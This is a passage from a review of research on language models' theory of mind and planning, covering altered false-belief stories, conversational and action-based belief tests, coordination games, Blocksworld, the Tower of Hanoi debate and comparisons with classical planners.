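GPT-4 therefore failed to infer what Anna knew from what she could see, but this does not show that it could make no use of her beliefs. That inference is itself part of theory of mind, however, so the added sentence supplied part of what the test was meant to measure. The models also had to answer in at most 30 tokens, so the experiment cannot show whether GPT-4 would have made the inference if it had first written out its reasoning.

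### GPT-4, people and the faux pas test

Ullman had assumed that his changes would not matter to anyone with theory of mind. Strachan, Albergo and colleagues (2024) tested this assumption in *Testing theory of mind in large language models and humans* by giving 757 people similarly altered stories. GPT models again did poorly, but people also failed on half of the alterations. Nobody would conclude that those people lacked theory of mind, so a model's failure on the same stories is only weak evidence that the model lacks it.

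The same study compared language models with people on five established tests. GPT-4 and people both did almost perfectly on standard false-belief stories. GPT-4 did better than people at recognising irony, understanding hints, and explaining why characters in the "strange stories" say things that are not literally true. It scored below people only on the faux pas test, in which a character says something hurtful without realising it.

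In one faux pas story, Jill has just put up new curtains in her new house. Her friend Lisa comes round, calls them horrible and says she hopes Jill will replace them. The key question is whether Lisa knew the curtains were new, and the expected answer is no. GPT-4 identified that the remark would hurt Jill, but usually answered that the story didn't make clear whether Lisa knew. Of 349 answers from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, only two stated that the speaker knew.

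Strachan and colleagues considered three explanations. The models might have been unable to infer what Lisa knew, they might have treated both possibilities as equally likely, or they might have inferred which was more likely without committing to it. When the researchers then asked whether it was *more likely* that the speaker knew or did not know, GPT-4 got every story right, which favours the last explanation.

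A model that always assumed the speaker did not know would also have got every story right, so the researchers wrote new stories in three versions. In one version the remark suggested that the speaker knew, in another it suggested that the speaker did not know, and in the third it gave no clue. GPT-4's answers shifted in the right direction, as people's did. It was unsure in 42 of 90 answers when there was no clue, but in only 6 of 90 when the remark suggested that the speaker did not know. Meta's LLaMA2-70B had beaten people on the original faux pas test, but its high score came largely from assuming ignorance, since it answered the version without a clue in much the same way as the version in which the speaker seemed to know.

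GPT-4 thus scored low on this test mostly because it was cautious. The researchers suspect this caution came from OpenAI's training against made-up facts. That is plausible, but they had no version of GPT-4 without that training to compare. It's also debatable whether the cautious answer was wrong, because the story never states what Lisa knew, while the scoring rewards a reasonable guess.

Google researchers and their colleagues tested how well language models reason about nested mental states, such as beliefs about beliefs, in *LLMs achieve adult human performance on higher-order theory of mind tasks* (Street, Siy and colleagues, 2024). "Tom thinks that Mia wants Leo to believe her" has three levels, and the hardest questions had six. GPT-4 matched adults overall and beat them on the six-level questions. The researchers concluded that the best models had a general capacity for theory of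 mind. The six-level result alone is weaker evidence for this than it may seem, since people struggle with such sentences partly because they have to keep them in mind, while GPT-4 has the full text in its context window.

### Memorised patterns or a brittle ability

*Understanding Large Language Models* (2026), a review, points out that published theory-of-mind tests were probably in GPT-4's training data. But GPT-4 was not simply repeating memorized answers. A research assistant who did not know what Kosinski hoped to find wrote new stories for him in August 2021, just before the models' training data ended. Strachan's team also wrote new stories for each published test, and GPT-4 did about as well on them as on the published ones.

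A more serious possibility is that models learned a general pattern from many similar stories, in which someone leaves, something moves, and the person who left is wrong about where it is. This explains GPT-3.5's results well. GPT-3.5 passed false-belief stories but failed when the character knew the truth. It predicted that even Mark, who had moved the cat, would look in the wrong place. The pattern also explains why GPT-4 favoured jam when Anna could see the ice cream.

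Applying a familiar false-belief pattern does not explain the rest of GPT-4's record. GPT-4 solved three-quarters of Kosinski's tasks, each of which included six true-belief stories that a model applying the pattern would get wrong. It also responded to small clues about what a speaker knew in Strachan's faux pas stories, where nobody moves anything. GPT-4 seems to have had some real ability to work out what characters believe, though a familiar type of story could lead it to apply the pattern instead.

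Pang, Pang and colleagues (2025), in *Do large language models have a theory of mind?*, a letter replying to Kosinski, asked for stronger evidence than this. Researchers who study animals try to rule out simpler explanations, such as learned associations, before crediting an animal with theory of mind, and they called for similar tests of language models. Ullman went further, arguing that even a model that passed every variation might lack theory of mind, because people judge a mind partly by what they know about the process behind its behaviour. A child also learns from far less language than a model does. This is a reasonable objection to the claim that models understand people as people do. It matters less for predicting whether a model will correctly judge what a person knows, which depends on how reliably the model behaves.

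### Reasoning models on the altered stories

Many of the old failures disappeared in models trained to reason before answering. *Reasoning Promotes Robustness in Theory of Mind Tasks* (de Haan, van der Putten and van Duijn, 2026) tested GPT-5, DeepSeek R1, Grok-3-mini, and Anthropic's Claude with and without its reasoning mode. Almost every answer to the Sally-Anne stories was right. Newer models might have seen Ullman's alterations in training, so the researchers wrote new stories on the same principles. They reported results for seven of his eight alterations.

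On five of the seven alterations, Claude with reasoning scored full marks, the other reasoning models scored between 85% and 90%, and Claude without reasoning scored 70%. In one of these stories, Jake puts toys in a shoe box, labels it himself and later reads "nike shoes" on the label. Claude without reasoning answered that Jake would believe the box contained shoes, but corrected itself when the researchers asked why, so they gave it half marks. These percentages are rough, since each alteration had only one story and two questions.

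Almost every model failed on the two remaining alterations. In one, Adu leaves a flower on a chest and goes to school. Lin moves it onto a suitcase and leaves. Adu comes back into the room, and the model has to predict where he will look. The researchers' expected answer was the suitcase, because he could see the flower there, but every model chose the chest. The researchers suggest that solving the problem requires picturing the scene.

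The wording offers a simpler explanation. In Ullman's original story, the returning character looks around the room, but the new one states only that Adu enters and doesn't know what happened while he was away. He might well turn to the chest before noticing the suitcase, so the models' answer is defensible. De Haan's team did not give the new stories to people, who might have answered the same way.

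So the reasoning models overcame most of the brittleness in this small test, and some of what remained may have been due to flaws in the stories. A larger set of results, published by Hyunwoo Kim and colleagues in 2025 and reproduced in De Haan's paper, is less encouraging. On reworded Sally-Anne stories, GPT-4o, a non-reasoning model, got 38.5% of the false-belief questions and 80.5% of the true-belief questions right. OpenAI's o1-preview got 100% and 36%. In another reasoning model, o3-mini, more reasoning effort raised the false-belief score from 62.5% to 99.5% but lowered the true-belief score from 65.5% to 28.5%. These models seem to have followed the familiar pattern and expected characters to be wrong even when they were not. But o1 improved on true-belief stories with more effort, though only to 49%, so longer reasoning does not always have this effect.

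De Haan and colleagues conclude that reasoning models use an existing ability more reliably and have not gained a new one. They rely partly on a finding by Yang Yue and colleagues (2025) that reasoning training makes a model more likely to reach solutions it could already find, but does not add solutions that the original model could not reach. Claude's correction of its answer about Jake fits this view, as does the earlier finding that GPT-4 could usually solve the ice-cream story with one extra hint. But de Haan and colleagues did not test the claim directly by sampling many answers from a model before and after reasoning training. Claude with reasoning switched off can't serve as the "before" model because it has already had this training.

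### Stories that do not mention belief

Classic false-belief tests give the respondent a lot of help. The story mentions two possible locations, and the question is often about what a character thinks, which signals that beliefs matter. Yang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) removed this help in *Are LLMs Smarter Than Chimpanzees?* In one of their stories, Mark throws a stick for his dog, Rufus, in a park. Rufus stops deeper in the trees beside an injured person whom Mark can't see, and doesn't come back when Mark calls. The question is simply whether Mark will look for the dog or call an ambulance next. To rule out the ambulance, the respondent has to notice that Mark doesn't know about the injured person.

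On 500 such questions, each with two options, GPT-4o scored 49%, no better than guessing. GPT-5 scored 58% and GPT-5.4 scored 61%, while Gemini 3 Pro and Claude 4.5 Opus scored highest, at 67% and 69%. Two people tested on 50 questions scored 92%. That is a small sample, but the gap is too large to be explained by chance. GPT-5.4 scored 90% on an older set of short stories about where objects are, so its success on the standard format had not fully carried over to these questions.

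The models might have answered based on how the story would probably continue instead of what Mark knew, since in stories somebody usually finds an injured person in the woods. But people know this convention too, and it rarely misled them. Another possible weakness is that GPT-5 wrote the questions, though human checkers revised about 40% of the material.

A second test had 1,000 longer stories, and in half of them a character acted on something they could not have known. Claude 4.5 Opus judged 68% of the stories correctly and people judged 76% correctly, so the test was hard for people too. Other models strongly favored one answer. GPT-4o accepted almost every story and caught only 10% of the errors, while Gemini 3 Pro caught 86% but also rejected most of the stories without errors.

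Longer reasoning made little difference to scores on the questions about what a character would do next. GPT-5 scored 57% at its lowest reasoning setting and 58% at its highest, though DeepSeek's reasoning models scored seven or eight points higher than their non-reasoning counterparts. Larger models did only slightly better. Telling models to pay attention to what the character knew helped much more, raising scores by an average of 14.8 percentage points and the best score to 85%. Most models could evidently keep track of a character's knowledge better than their first scores suggested, but often didn't do so without being told.

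That also helps to reconcile the two 2026 studies. Extra reasoning is useful when the question makes clear what to reason about, as a question about Jake's belief does, but less useful when nothing in the question points to the missing knowledge. In one case, DeepSeek R1 generated about 2,100 tokens of reasoning without inferring that the character could not know the crucial fact.

Even with the prompt about knowledge, the best model scored below people who had not received it. Both studies also tested models older than Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, so their scores do not measure the best systems of December 2026. A model's story scores also do not directly predict how well it does in situations where it takes part itself. *Assessing mentalization in humans and large language models* (Sohail, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) found that GPT-5 adapted better than people did in rock-paper-scissors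 against opponents of varying sophistication, although it had done little better than guessing on the story about Mark and his dog.

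## Theory of mind in conversation and action

Suppose a meeting moves to another room while Ben is out. A colleague who answers "no" when asked whether Ben has heard about the move understands what Ben knows. Using that understanding to message Ben before he walks to the old room is harder, because nobody has asked about him. The colleague has to notice that Ben missed the announcement, realise that it matters, and act in time. Story tests mostly measure whether a model can answer the question, while newer tests measure whether it also acts on the answer.

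### Literal and functional theory of mind

Matthew Riemer and colleagues, most of them at IBM, named these abilities in *Position: Theory of Mind Benchmarks are Broken for Large Language Models* (2024). Literal theory of mind is the ability to predict what others will do, and functional theory of mind is the ability to adapt one's own behaviour to them. Psychologists can usually test people's predictions alone, because a person who foresees a rival's next move will normally act on it. Riemer's team argues that researchers can't assume this of a language model, whose predictions may not influence its choices.

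Their main example is 100 rounds of rock-paper-scissors against an opponent that always makes the same move. A win earns 1 point, a tie 0 and a loss −1. The researchers measured regret, the average number of points per round by which a player falls short of the best possible play:

regret = (1/*T*) × Σ (*r*\* − *r*)

Here *T* is the number of rounds, *r* is what the player earned in a round and *r*\* is what the best reply would have earned. Against an opponent who always plays rock, paper earns 1 point every round. A player who uses all three moves equally often averages 0 points, so that player's regret is 1.

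Llama-2 70B, an open model from Meta, predicted the opponent's next move correctly 96.8% of the time. If it had always played the best reply to its own predictions, its regret would have been 0.048, but its actual regret was 0.971, only slightly better than random play would give. The best language model in this experiment, Mixtral, had a regret of 0.542.

The experiment clearly shows that a model can predict what another player will do and still fail to act on that prediction, but only in fairly weak models. GPT-5 later adapted better than people did in a harder version of the same game. It is also unclear what the game measures, since a simple program that learned by trial and error which moves scored best had a regret of only 0.083 without representing anyone's beliefs. Riemer and colleagues accept this because they care whether an agent adapts, not how. Tests in which people have different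 information come closer to measuring theory of mind in the usual sense.

### Who heard what, and what they will do next

*FANToM* (Kim, Sclar and colleagues, 2023) tested models on 256 conversations in which people leave and come back. In one, Kailey goes to get a coffee while her friends discuss Linda's dog, a golden retriever. The model reads the transcript and then answers six types of question, all of which depend on who was present when the breed came up. Two ask what breed Kailey would think the dog is, first in the model's own words and then as a choice between two answers. Two ask who could say what breed it is, first as a list and then as a yes or no for each person. The last two reveal the breed and ask who knows it, again as a list and as a yes or no for each person.

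With step-by-step reasoning, GPT-4 got every question in a set (excluding the free-text one) right 26.6% of the time in June 2023, and 14.8% of the time when the researchers repeated the test in October. People scored 87.5%. The comparison is somewhat unfair to GPT-4, because the 11 student volunteers did not have to answer the yes-or-no questions. But even in June, GPT-4's answers about whether a given person knew something agreed across question formats only 73% of the time, which makes them a poor basis for deciding how to act.

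*SimpleToM* (Gu, Tafjord and colleagues, 2024) found a different weakness in models that identified beliefs almost perfectly. In one of its 1,147 two-sentence stories, a can of Pringles contains mouldy chips, and Mary picks it up in a supermarket and walks to the cashier. The model has to say whether Mary is aware of the mould, whether she will pay or report it, and, after being told that she paid, whether that was reasonable. Guessing would give 50% on each question.

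| Model | Is she aware? | What will she do? | Was it reasonable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 96.6% | 63.0% | 19.5% |
| GPT-5 | 98.5% | 64.4% | 40.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 97.3% | 73.8% | 65.8% |
| o1-preview | 95.6% | 84.1% | 59.5% |

GPT-4 almost always recognised that characters like Mary did not know a key fact, but usually judged their behaviour as if they did. The question of whether Mary acted reasonably is a little ambiguous, since buying mouldy food is a bad result whether or not she knew about the mould. But GPT-5 did barely better than GPT-4 on the unambiguous question of what she would do next.

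Reminding a model of its own answer about a character's awareness raised Claude 3.5 Sonnet's score on predicting the character's next action from 67.0% to 96.9%, and GPT-4o's from 49.5% to 82.8%. Telling GPT-4o to think step by step raised its score only to 62.8%. In one story, Emily's neighbour sees her carrying a toolbox with a venomous snake hidden inside. GPT-4o reasoned at some length about the danger and concluded that the neighbour would call animal control, without considering that the neighbour could not see the snake. As in the story about Mark and his dog, models often failed to consider what a character knew when the question did not mention it.

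### Choosing the same word as a partner

In those tests the model only reads about other people. *Beyond Sally-Anne* (Rocca, Boukortt and colleagues, 2026) has the model play a coordination game. Two copies of a model receive different professions and the same list of four words. They win if they choose the same word, but they cannot communicate.

In one game, the players are a tailor and a surgeon, and the words are *fabric*, *scalpel*, *stitches* and *bicycle*. If each knows the other's profession, the natural choice is *stitches*, which suits both. The game is harder when the tailor knows the partner is a surgeon but the surgeon knows nothing about the tailor. Both players are told who knows what.

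The surgeon has no reason to think of tailoring, so *fabric* is a poor choice. But the surgeon knows that the partner is aware of the surgeon's profession, and can expect the partner to choose the most surgical word, *scalpel*. The tailor has to follow the same reasoning from the surgeon's side, which means rejecting *fabric* and seeing that *stitches* looks like common ground only to someone who knows both professions. Both should therefore choose *scalpel*.

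Rocca's team tested 14 models on ten pairs of professions, with three prompts. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro made the expected choice in nearly every game when at least one player knew the other's profession. When only one player knew, most of the other models made the expected choice in about 20–30% of games. Two players choosing at random would both choose the expected word in about 6% of games. Most failures came from the better-informed player, who chose either the shared word or a word from its own profession.

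Models did worst when neither player knew the other's profession and the expected word was *bicycle*, which is unrelated to either profession. Most models failed almost every time unless the prompt told them to consider what the other player knew, and even then they succeeded in only 10–30% of games. Gemini also struggled without that prompt. These failures are weaker evidence of poor theory of mind, because *bicycle* is not the only sensible choice. *Stitches* also stands out from the list, because it is related to both *fabric* and *scalpel*. Two players who both chose it would win the game, but the researchers would count their success as accidental.

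The researchers conclude that only frontier models can handle the game, but Gemini 3.1 Pro was the only full-size frontier model they tested. Most of the other models were small open ones, and the researchers did not test any people.

### Giving someone a false belief

*Theory of Mind and Persuasion Beyond Conversation* (Slater, Mecattaf et al., 2026) reverses the Sally-Anne task. The model has to give Sally a false belief instead of predicting that she will be wrong. It cannot talk to the characters, but it can move them and objects between rooms. The characters go wherever the model sends them and believe what they have seen.

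In one goal, Olivia must end up in the cafeteria, believing that the laptop is in the break room when it is in reception. The model can bring Olivia and the laptop to the break room, send her to the cafeteria, and then take the laptop to reception. If it moves the laptop while she is watching, the plan fails. Harder goals combine up to three such requirements or involve beliefs about another character's beliefs.

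The researchers gave 600 of these tasks to six models and divided the same tasks among 40 people. They also turned each task into a story with questions to compare how well a model answered with how well it acted. A model passed the question version only if it got every question right. The table gives results for goals that include a false belief and for goals in which everyone ends up believing the truth. The percentages come from the study's published counts and statistics.

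| | Answering questions, false beliefs | Creating false beliefs | Creating true beliefs |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 77% | 80% | 88% |
| People | Not tested | 55% | 89% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 81% | 48% | 64% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 81% | 36% | 77% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 84% | 34% | 69% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 10% | 0% | 88% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 7% | 0% | 86% |

Gemini 2.5 Pro answered more questions correctly than GPT-5 but achieved fewer than half as many false-belief goals. This strongly supports Riemer's claim that success at either answering or acting does not guarantee success at the other. GPT-5 acted about as well as it answered, which shows that the gap can close. It also achieved 74 goals for which it had answered at least one of the matching questions incorrectly.

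### Working together in a simulated house

*EnactToM* (Juneja, Lu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models can cooperate when each has private information. Two to four agents tidy a simulated 3D house. Each agent cannot enter certain rooms and may send only a few messages.

In one failed attempt, three agents could each send one message. The first knew that a picture frame belonged on cabinet 43 in the kitchen, but could not enter the kitchen. The second knew where the frame was, but could not enter that room. The third could fetch the frame but did not know where to put it. The first agent should have named the cabinet immediately, but it searched for objects and did other chores instead. On turn 5, the second agent guessed and told the third to use cabinet 40. The third put the frame there on turn 10. The first agent named the right cabinet on turn 16, when it was too late to help.

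The study compares seven models, including GPT-5.4 and two Gemini models, on a standard and a hard set of tasks, and afterwards asks each agent what another agent knows. On the hard set, the models completed about 5% of tasks when each attempt is counted separately, and no model completed any task in all three of its attempts. They passed the belief questions in 45% of single attempts on average, and in all three attempts about 16% of the time. The headline comparison of 0% with 45% exaggerates the gap because it sets success in all three attempts against success in single attempts.

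On the standard set, by contrast, Gemini Flash completed 42.5% of the tasks but passed only 27.5% of the belief questions, and Gemini Pro showed a similar pattern. Every model did better on the belief questions in the hard set than in the standard set. The hard tasks therefore seem to have come with easier questions, which widened the gap between answering questions and completing tasks.

An AI agent wrote the tasks in the hard set using earlier tasks as examples, and leading models had failed 90% of those examples. Low scores on such a set show that models have weaknesses, but not how often these would matter in ordinary cooperation. The sample is also small. The study describes 150 tasks in each set, but the percentages it reports are consistent with only 40.

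### Theory of mind, planning, memory or perception

An agent that tells its partner something too late may not have realised that the partner needed to know. Or it may have planned badly, forgotten the fact, or failed to find an object. The three studies from 2026 try to separate these causes in different ways.

The word game does so by being simple. A player chooses one of four words using a short prompt that contains all the information, so there is no long plan to follow and nothing to see or remember. When only one player knew the other's profession, the most common problem in the losing models' written reasoning was a mistake about what the partner knew, or a failure to consider it, which points to a weakness in theory of mind. But in many lost games, the models described both players' knowledge correctly in their reasoning and still failed to match. These findings are somewhat uncertain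 because Gemini 3.1 Pro classified the errors, and Rocca and colleagues did not formally check its labels against human ones.

Slater and colleagues can compare each action with answers to questions about the same beliefs. Gemini 2.5 Pro answered 84% of the questions correctly, which suggests that it could usually work out who would believe what, so many of its failures probably came from planning. The two Haiku models created true beliefs about as often as people did, so they could operate the simulation and carry out several steps. But they almost never created false beliefs and failed most of the questions, so they seem to have had trouble reasoning about false beliefs. The comparison does not fully separate this problem from planning, because creating a false belief can also require a harder plan. To mislead Olivia, a model must first put the laptop somewhere other than its final location.

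Juneja and colleagues ran each candidate task with all private information revealed to every agent, and discarded it if the agents still failed. Without this check, 51% of the generated tasks would have been impossible even with full information. The check rules out many failures of perception and movement, but it does not isolate theory of mind, because sharing all the information also removes the need to ration messages and remember who has heard what. In a manual review, the researchers attributed 37 of 40 failures to poor coordination of knowledge, but that category includes bad timing and wasted messages. When they allowed the private notes to include advice on whom to tell and what to say, the average success rate rose from 26.7% to 43.5%, so working out whom to inform was part of the difficulty, but apparently not all of it.

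The evidence suggests that the stronger models' problem is failing to use their representations of beliefs at the right moment, more than being unable to form them. This counts as a failure of theory of mind under Riemer's functional definition, which judges the resulting behaviour, though not under every definition. The cause still matters for fixing the problem, since better memory or planning might help without any change in how the model reasons about minds.

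### The reply that people fail too

The reply that people also fail the altered stories applies to these tests too. In Slater's study, people achieved only 55% of the false-belief goals, even though the researchers had excluded anyone who could not pass two practice tasks. The final study let participants drag characters and objects around a picture because people had done unexpectedly badly with a text-only version in a pilot. Like agents, people can fail to account for what a partner cannot see. Juneja's team cites a 2003 experiment in which adults who had full access to a partner's perspective still fell back on their own.

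But the reply does not show that models do as well as people. People did far better than GPT-4 at keeping track of who had heard what in a conversation. Their success in Slater's task also varied less between settings such as a hospital and a hotel than GPT-5's did, which suggests that they relied less on the details of the scene. Some of their errors may reflect limited effort, since they were paid volunteers with one attempt at each task.

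The reply also cannot be checked in the household study, where models did worst, because that study tested no people. Its 0% therefore does not show how far models are from human performance. Three people with one message each might also have put the picture frame on the wrong cabinet. All three studies from 2026 also predate Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra.

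## Planning in Blocksworld and the Tower of Hanoi

The sum and poem in Bubeck et al. showed that GPT-4 could fail at planning, but not how often. Researchers in automated planning, a branch of AI much older than language models, were able to measure the failure rate because they can generate as many problems as they like and check every answer with a program. One of their standard settings is Blocksworld, in which a hand rearranges blocks on a table.

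### What a planning problem is

A planning problem consists of a starting state, a goal and a set of actions. A state is the list of facts that hold at one moment, such as "C is on A" or "the hand is empty". Each action has preconditions, the facts that must hold for the action to be possible, and effects, the facts it makes true or false. A plan is a sequence of possible actions that leads from the starting state to one where the goal holds.

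In Blocksworld, a hand can pick up a block from the table, put one down, stack one on another, or unstack one from another. It holds one block at a time and can only take a block that is clear, meaning nothing is on top of it.

Suppose block C is on block A, and blocks A and B are on the table. The goal is a tower with A on B and B on C.

| Action | Why it is possible | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Unstack C from A | C is clear and the hand is empty | The hand holds C; A is clear |
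| Put down C | The hand holds C | All three blocks are on the table |
| Pick up B | B is clear and the hand is empty | The hand holds B |
| Stack B on C | C is clear | B is on C; C is no longer clear |
| Pick up A | A is clear and the hand is empty | The hand holds A |
| Stack A on B | B is clear | A is on B and B is on C |

The order matters because the two parts of the goal interfere with each other. Putting B on C at the start takes only two actions, but it leaves A at the bottom of the pile. Clearing A and putting it straight onto B doesn't work either, because A then has to come off again before B can move.

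Longer problems are harder because the number of possible action sequences grows exponentially with their length. With three actions available at every step, there are 3⁶ = 729 sequences of six actions and about 3.5 billion of twenty. Many sequences lead to the same arrangement, but the number of arrangements also grows quickly as blocks are added. Three blocks can stand in 13 arrangements, five blocks in 501, and ten blocks in almost 59 million.

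A classical planner is a program that searches these states systematically. It works out which states it can reach with one action, continues from the most promising one, and goes back to another if that path turns out badly. To estimate how far a state is from the goal, a planner can solve an easier version of the problem in which actions never make a fact false. In the example, the hand would still count as empty after picking up C, so the planner would not need to put C down. The easier version takes five actions, close to the true number, six.

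### GPT-4 in Blocksworld

Subbarao Kambhampati's group at Arizona State University turned such problems into a test for language models, *PlanBench* (Valmeekam, Olmo and colleagues, 2022). The model reads the rules and a problem in plain English and writes a plan. A program then translates the plan into formal notation and checks it. PlanBench also tests related abilities, such as predicting the result of a plan or changing it after something unexpected happens.

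*On the Planning Abilities of Large Language Models* (Valmeekam, Sreedharan and colleagues, 2023) tested GPT-4 on 600 Blocksworld problems with three to five blocks. GPT-4 solved 210 of them, or 35%. Of 50 people given one of these problems each, 39 (78%) found a valid plan. Showing GPT-4 an example that explained each action and tracked the resulting state raised its score only to 214.

The researchers then changed the names, so that "pick up" became "attack", "unstack" became "feast" and "stack" became "overcome". *Chasing Progress, Not Perfection* (2024) lists "craves" as the replacement for "on top of", so the goal in the example above would be for object A to crave object B and object B to crave object C. Renaming doesn't affect a classical planner, which treats names as arbitrary labels. But GPT-4 solved only 1 of the 600 renamed problems, or 54 when it had the explained example. When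 the new names were random strings, it solved none without an example and 12 with an ordinary one.

Valmeekam and colleagues concluded that GPT-4's successes probably came from pattern matching, because reasoning should still work when the names in a problem are changed. They divide planning into knowing what actions are available and ordering them so that they don't undo one another. Language models contain a lot of knowledge about possible actions, and a wedding plan requires little else. This may be why GPT-4 seemed better at planning in everyday use than it was in Blocksworld.

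GPT-4's results on the renamed problems show that it depended heavily on familiar words. They are weaker evidence that it could not reason at all, since people may also reason better about familiar things, and the 50 volunteers saw only the ordinary version. However, *LLMs Still Can't Plan; Can LRMs?* (Valmeekam, Stechly and Kambhampati, 2024) reports that GPT-4 solved only 10% of the renamed problems even when the prompt explained how to translate the names back, which makes this defence harder to sustain.

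### Pairing a model with a checker

Kambhampati's group still saw a use for language models in planning. *LLMs Can't Plan, But Can Help Planning in LLM-Modulo Frameworks* (2024) proposes that a model suggest plans and a reliable program check them. The group had already tried this with GPT-4 and a checker called VAL. If GPT-4's plan picked up block A while block C was on top of it, VAL would identify the unmet precondition, and GPT-4 would try again with that feedback.

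Valmeekam and colleagues report that, within 15 rounds of feedback, the method solved 41 of 50 ordinary Blocksworld problems that GPT-4 had failed. When it succeeded, it needed fewer than four rounds on average. It solved only 5 of 50 renamed problems. The checker ensures that the system never accepts an invalid plan, but the model still has to come up with a valid one.

The method also requires someone to describe the problem formally, which is practical for blocks or delivery trucks but much harder for a research project. GPT-4 could not do the checking itself, because the group had found that language models were no better at verifying plans than at making them.

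### The first reasoning model

In September 2024, Valmeekam and colleagues gave the same problems to o1-preview, an early version of OpenAI's first reasoning model. It solved 97.8% of the ordinary problems, 52.8% of those with misleading names and 37.3% of those with random names. GPT-4o had solved only 35.5% of the ordinary problems, and the group guessed that OpenAI had built o1 from a modified version of it. If they were right, most of the improvement came from training the model to reason, without a larger pretraining run.

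But o1-preview was still unreliable on longer problems. It solved only 23.6% of problems with 6 to 20 blocks and plans of at least 20 steps, even with ordinary names. Of 100 problems that had no solution, it recognised 27 as impossible and wrote a full but useless plan for 54. Fast Downward, a classical planner, solved all 600 original problems in about a quarter of a second each, at almost no cost, while o1-preview cost $42 per 100 problems. *Planning in Strawberry Fields* (Valmeekam, Stechly and colleagues, 2024) found that adding an outside checker improved o1's results further and guaranteed that any plan the system accepted was correct.

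### The Tower of Hanoi and "The Illusion of Thinking"

The Tower of Hanoi has three pegs and a stack of *n* disks, with the largest at the bottom. The player has to move the whole stack to another peg, one disk at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. To move the largest disk, the player must first move the other *n* − 1 disks to the spare peg, then move them again onto the largest. Each extra disk therefore doubles the minimum number of moves and adds one, so *n* disks take at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves. Three disks take 7 moves, eight take 255 and ten take 1,023.

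*The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, 2025), a paper from Apple, tested reasoning models without tools on the Tower of Hanoi and three other puzzles. On the Tower of Hanoi, Claude 3.7 Sonnet was almost perfect with five disks, but the models' accuracy began to collapse at seven or eight. Near that point the models also wrote less reasoning, although they had plenty of room for more. Giving them the algorithm did not help. The paper concludes that reasoning models fail to develop general problem-solving abilities.

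The most widely shared reply was Lawsen (2025), *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, which Anthropic's Claude Opus mostly wrote. According to The Decoder, Alex Lawsen later said he had meant it as a joke. Marcus, in *Five quick updates about that Apple reasoning paper*, dismissed it as full of errors. Its main objections still deserve an answer, and some are correct.

One objection is that the models ran out of tokens. Lawsen estimates that each move takes about 10 tokens, so a limit of 64,000 is enough for the 12-disk solution but not the 13-disk one. Eight disks need only about 2,550 tokens, so the limit cannot explain the collapse there. Lawsen acknowledges this and suggests that the models cut their answers short, as some of the answers stated. But Shojaee and colleagues found that with eight disks the first wrong move typically came at around move 40, which abbreviating the answer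 would not explain.

*Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal et al., 2025) tested the objection by asking Gemini 2.5 Pro for only a few moves at a time. The model still had difficulty at around eight disks. The objection therefore applies only to the tallest towers, and Apple has since removed those with more than 12 disks.

The objection about River Crossing, another of the puzzles, is stronger. Pairs of actors and agents have to cross a river, and no actor may be with someone else's agent unless their own agent is also there. With a boat for three, this is impossible for six or more pairs, yet Apple had counted the models' answers to these impossible puzzles as failures. It later removed these cases too, but pointed out that most of the models it tested had already failed with three pairs, which takes only 11 moves.

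Dellibarda Varela and colleagues found that Gemini 2.5 Pro had little difficulty with three pairs, which means not every reasoning model shared that failure. It also reliably solved puzzles with 100 pairs and a boat for four. It struggled most with five pairs and a boat for three, where very few sequences of crossings work. The number of pairs is therefore a poor measure of the puzzle's difficulty.

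Lawsen also asked several models to write a program that solves the puzzle with 15 disks, and they nearly always succeeded, though he ran few trials. Apple replied that such programs are probably in the training data and that its aim was to test reasoning without tools. Both points are reasonable, but the models evidently knew a method for solving the Tower of Hanoi, and with that method each move follows mechanically from the last. They therefore failed mainly at carrying out a long procedure, which also explains why giving them the algorithm made no difference. This makes Apple's Hanoi result weak evidence that the models could not plan.

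### Frontier models against classical planners

*Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners* (Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp, 2025) provides a better test of planning. The researchers generated 360 new problems in eight settings, including Blocksworld problems with up to 477 blocks. The language models had one attempt at each problem and no tools, while the planners had 30 minutes per problem. The plan validator VAL checked the models' plans. The researchers posted the study in November 2025 and later added Gemini 3.1 Pro.

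| Solver | Solved with ordinary names | Solved with random names |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 20 | 0 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 157 | 93 |
| GPT-5 | 205 | 152 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 245 | 231 |
| LAMA (classical planner) | 204 | 204 |
| Scorpion Maidu (classical planner) | 234 | 234 |

Scorpion Maidu won a category of the most recent international planning competition, in 2023. Gemini 3.1 Pro beat it on problems with ordinary names and nearly matched it on problems with random ones. Gemini's written reasoning shows that it sometimes recognised a familiar puzzle despite the random names, so its memory of similar problems may have helped. But in the four settings it never recognised, its total fell only from 141 with ordinary names to 134 with random ones. Kambhampati's group had argued that reasoning should still work when the names change, and by that standard Gemini 3.1 Pro does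 reason about these problems.

Classical planners still have advantages. Scorpion Maidu solved 31 of 45 problems about coordinating planetary rovers, while Gemini solved 16. The study accepted any valid plan, however long, but planners remain much better at finding the shortest one. Planners also often need only seconds on a single processor core, whereas the models need clusters of specialised chips. For problems already described formally, a planner is usually the better choice. But on problems of this kind, newer models have largely overcome the inability to plan that Kambhampati's group found in GPT-4. Corrêa and colleagues think GPT-5's large improvement over GPT-4.1 probably came from its training in reasoning.

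### How small errors add up

A model that can make a long plan may still fail to carry it out. With accuracy *p* on each step, it completes *t* steps without an error with probability *pᵗ*, which is 37% for 100 steps at 99%. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, turn the formula around to find the number of steps *H* at which the chance of success falls to *s*:

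*H* = ln(*s*) / ln(*p*)

A model that gets each step right 99% of the time has a 50% chance of completing a task of about 69 steps. At 99.9% accuracy, the length rises to about 693 steps, and at 99.99% to about 6,930. An improvement that would barely change the score on a test of single steps can thus make a model capable of tasks ten times as long.

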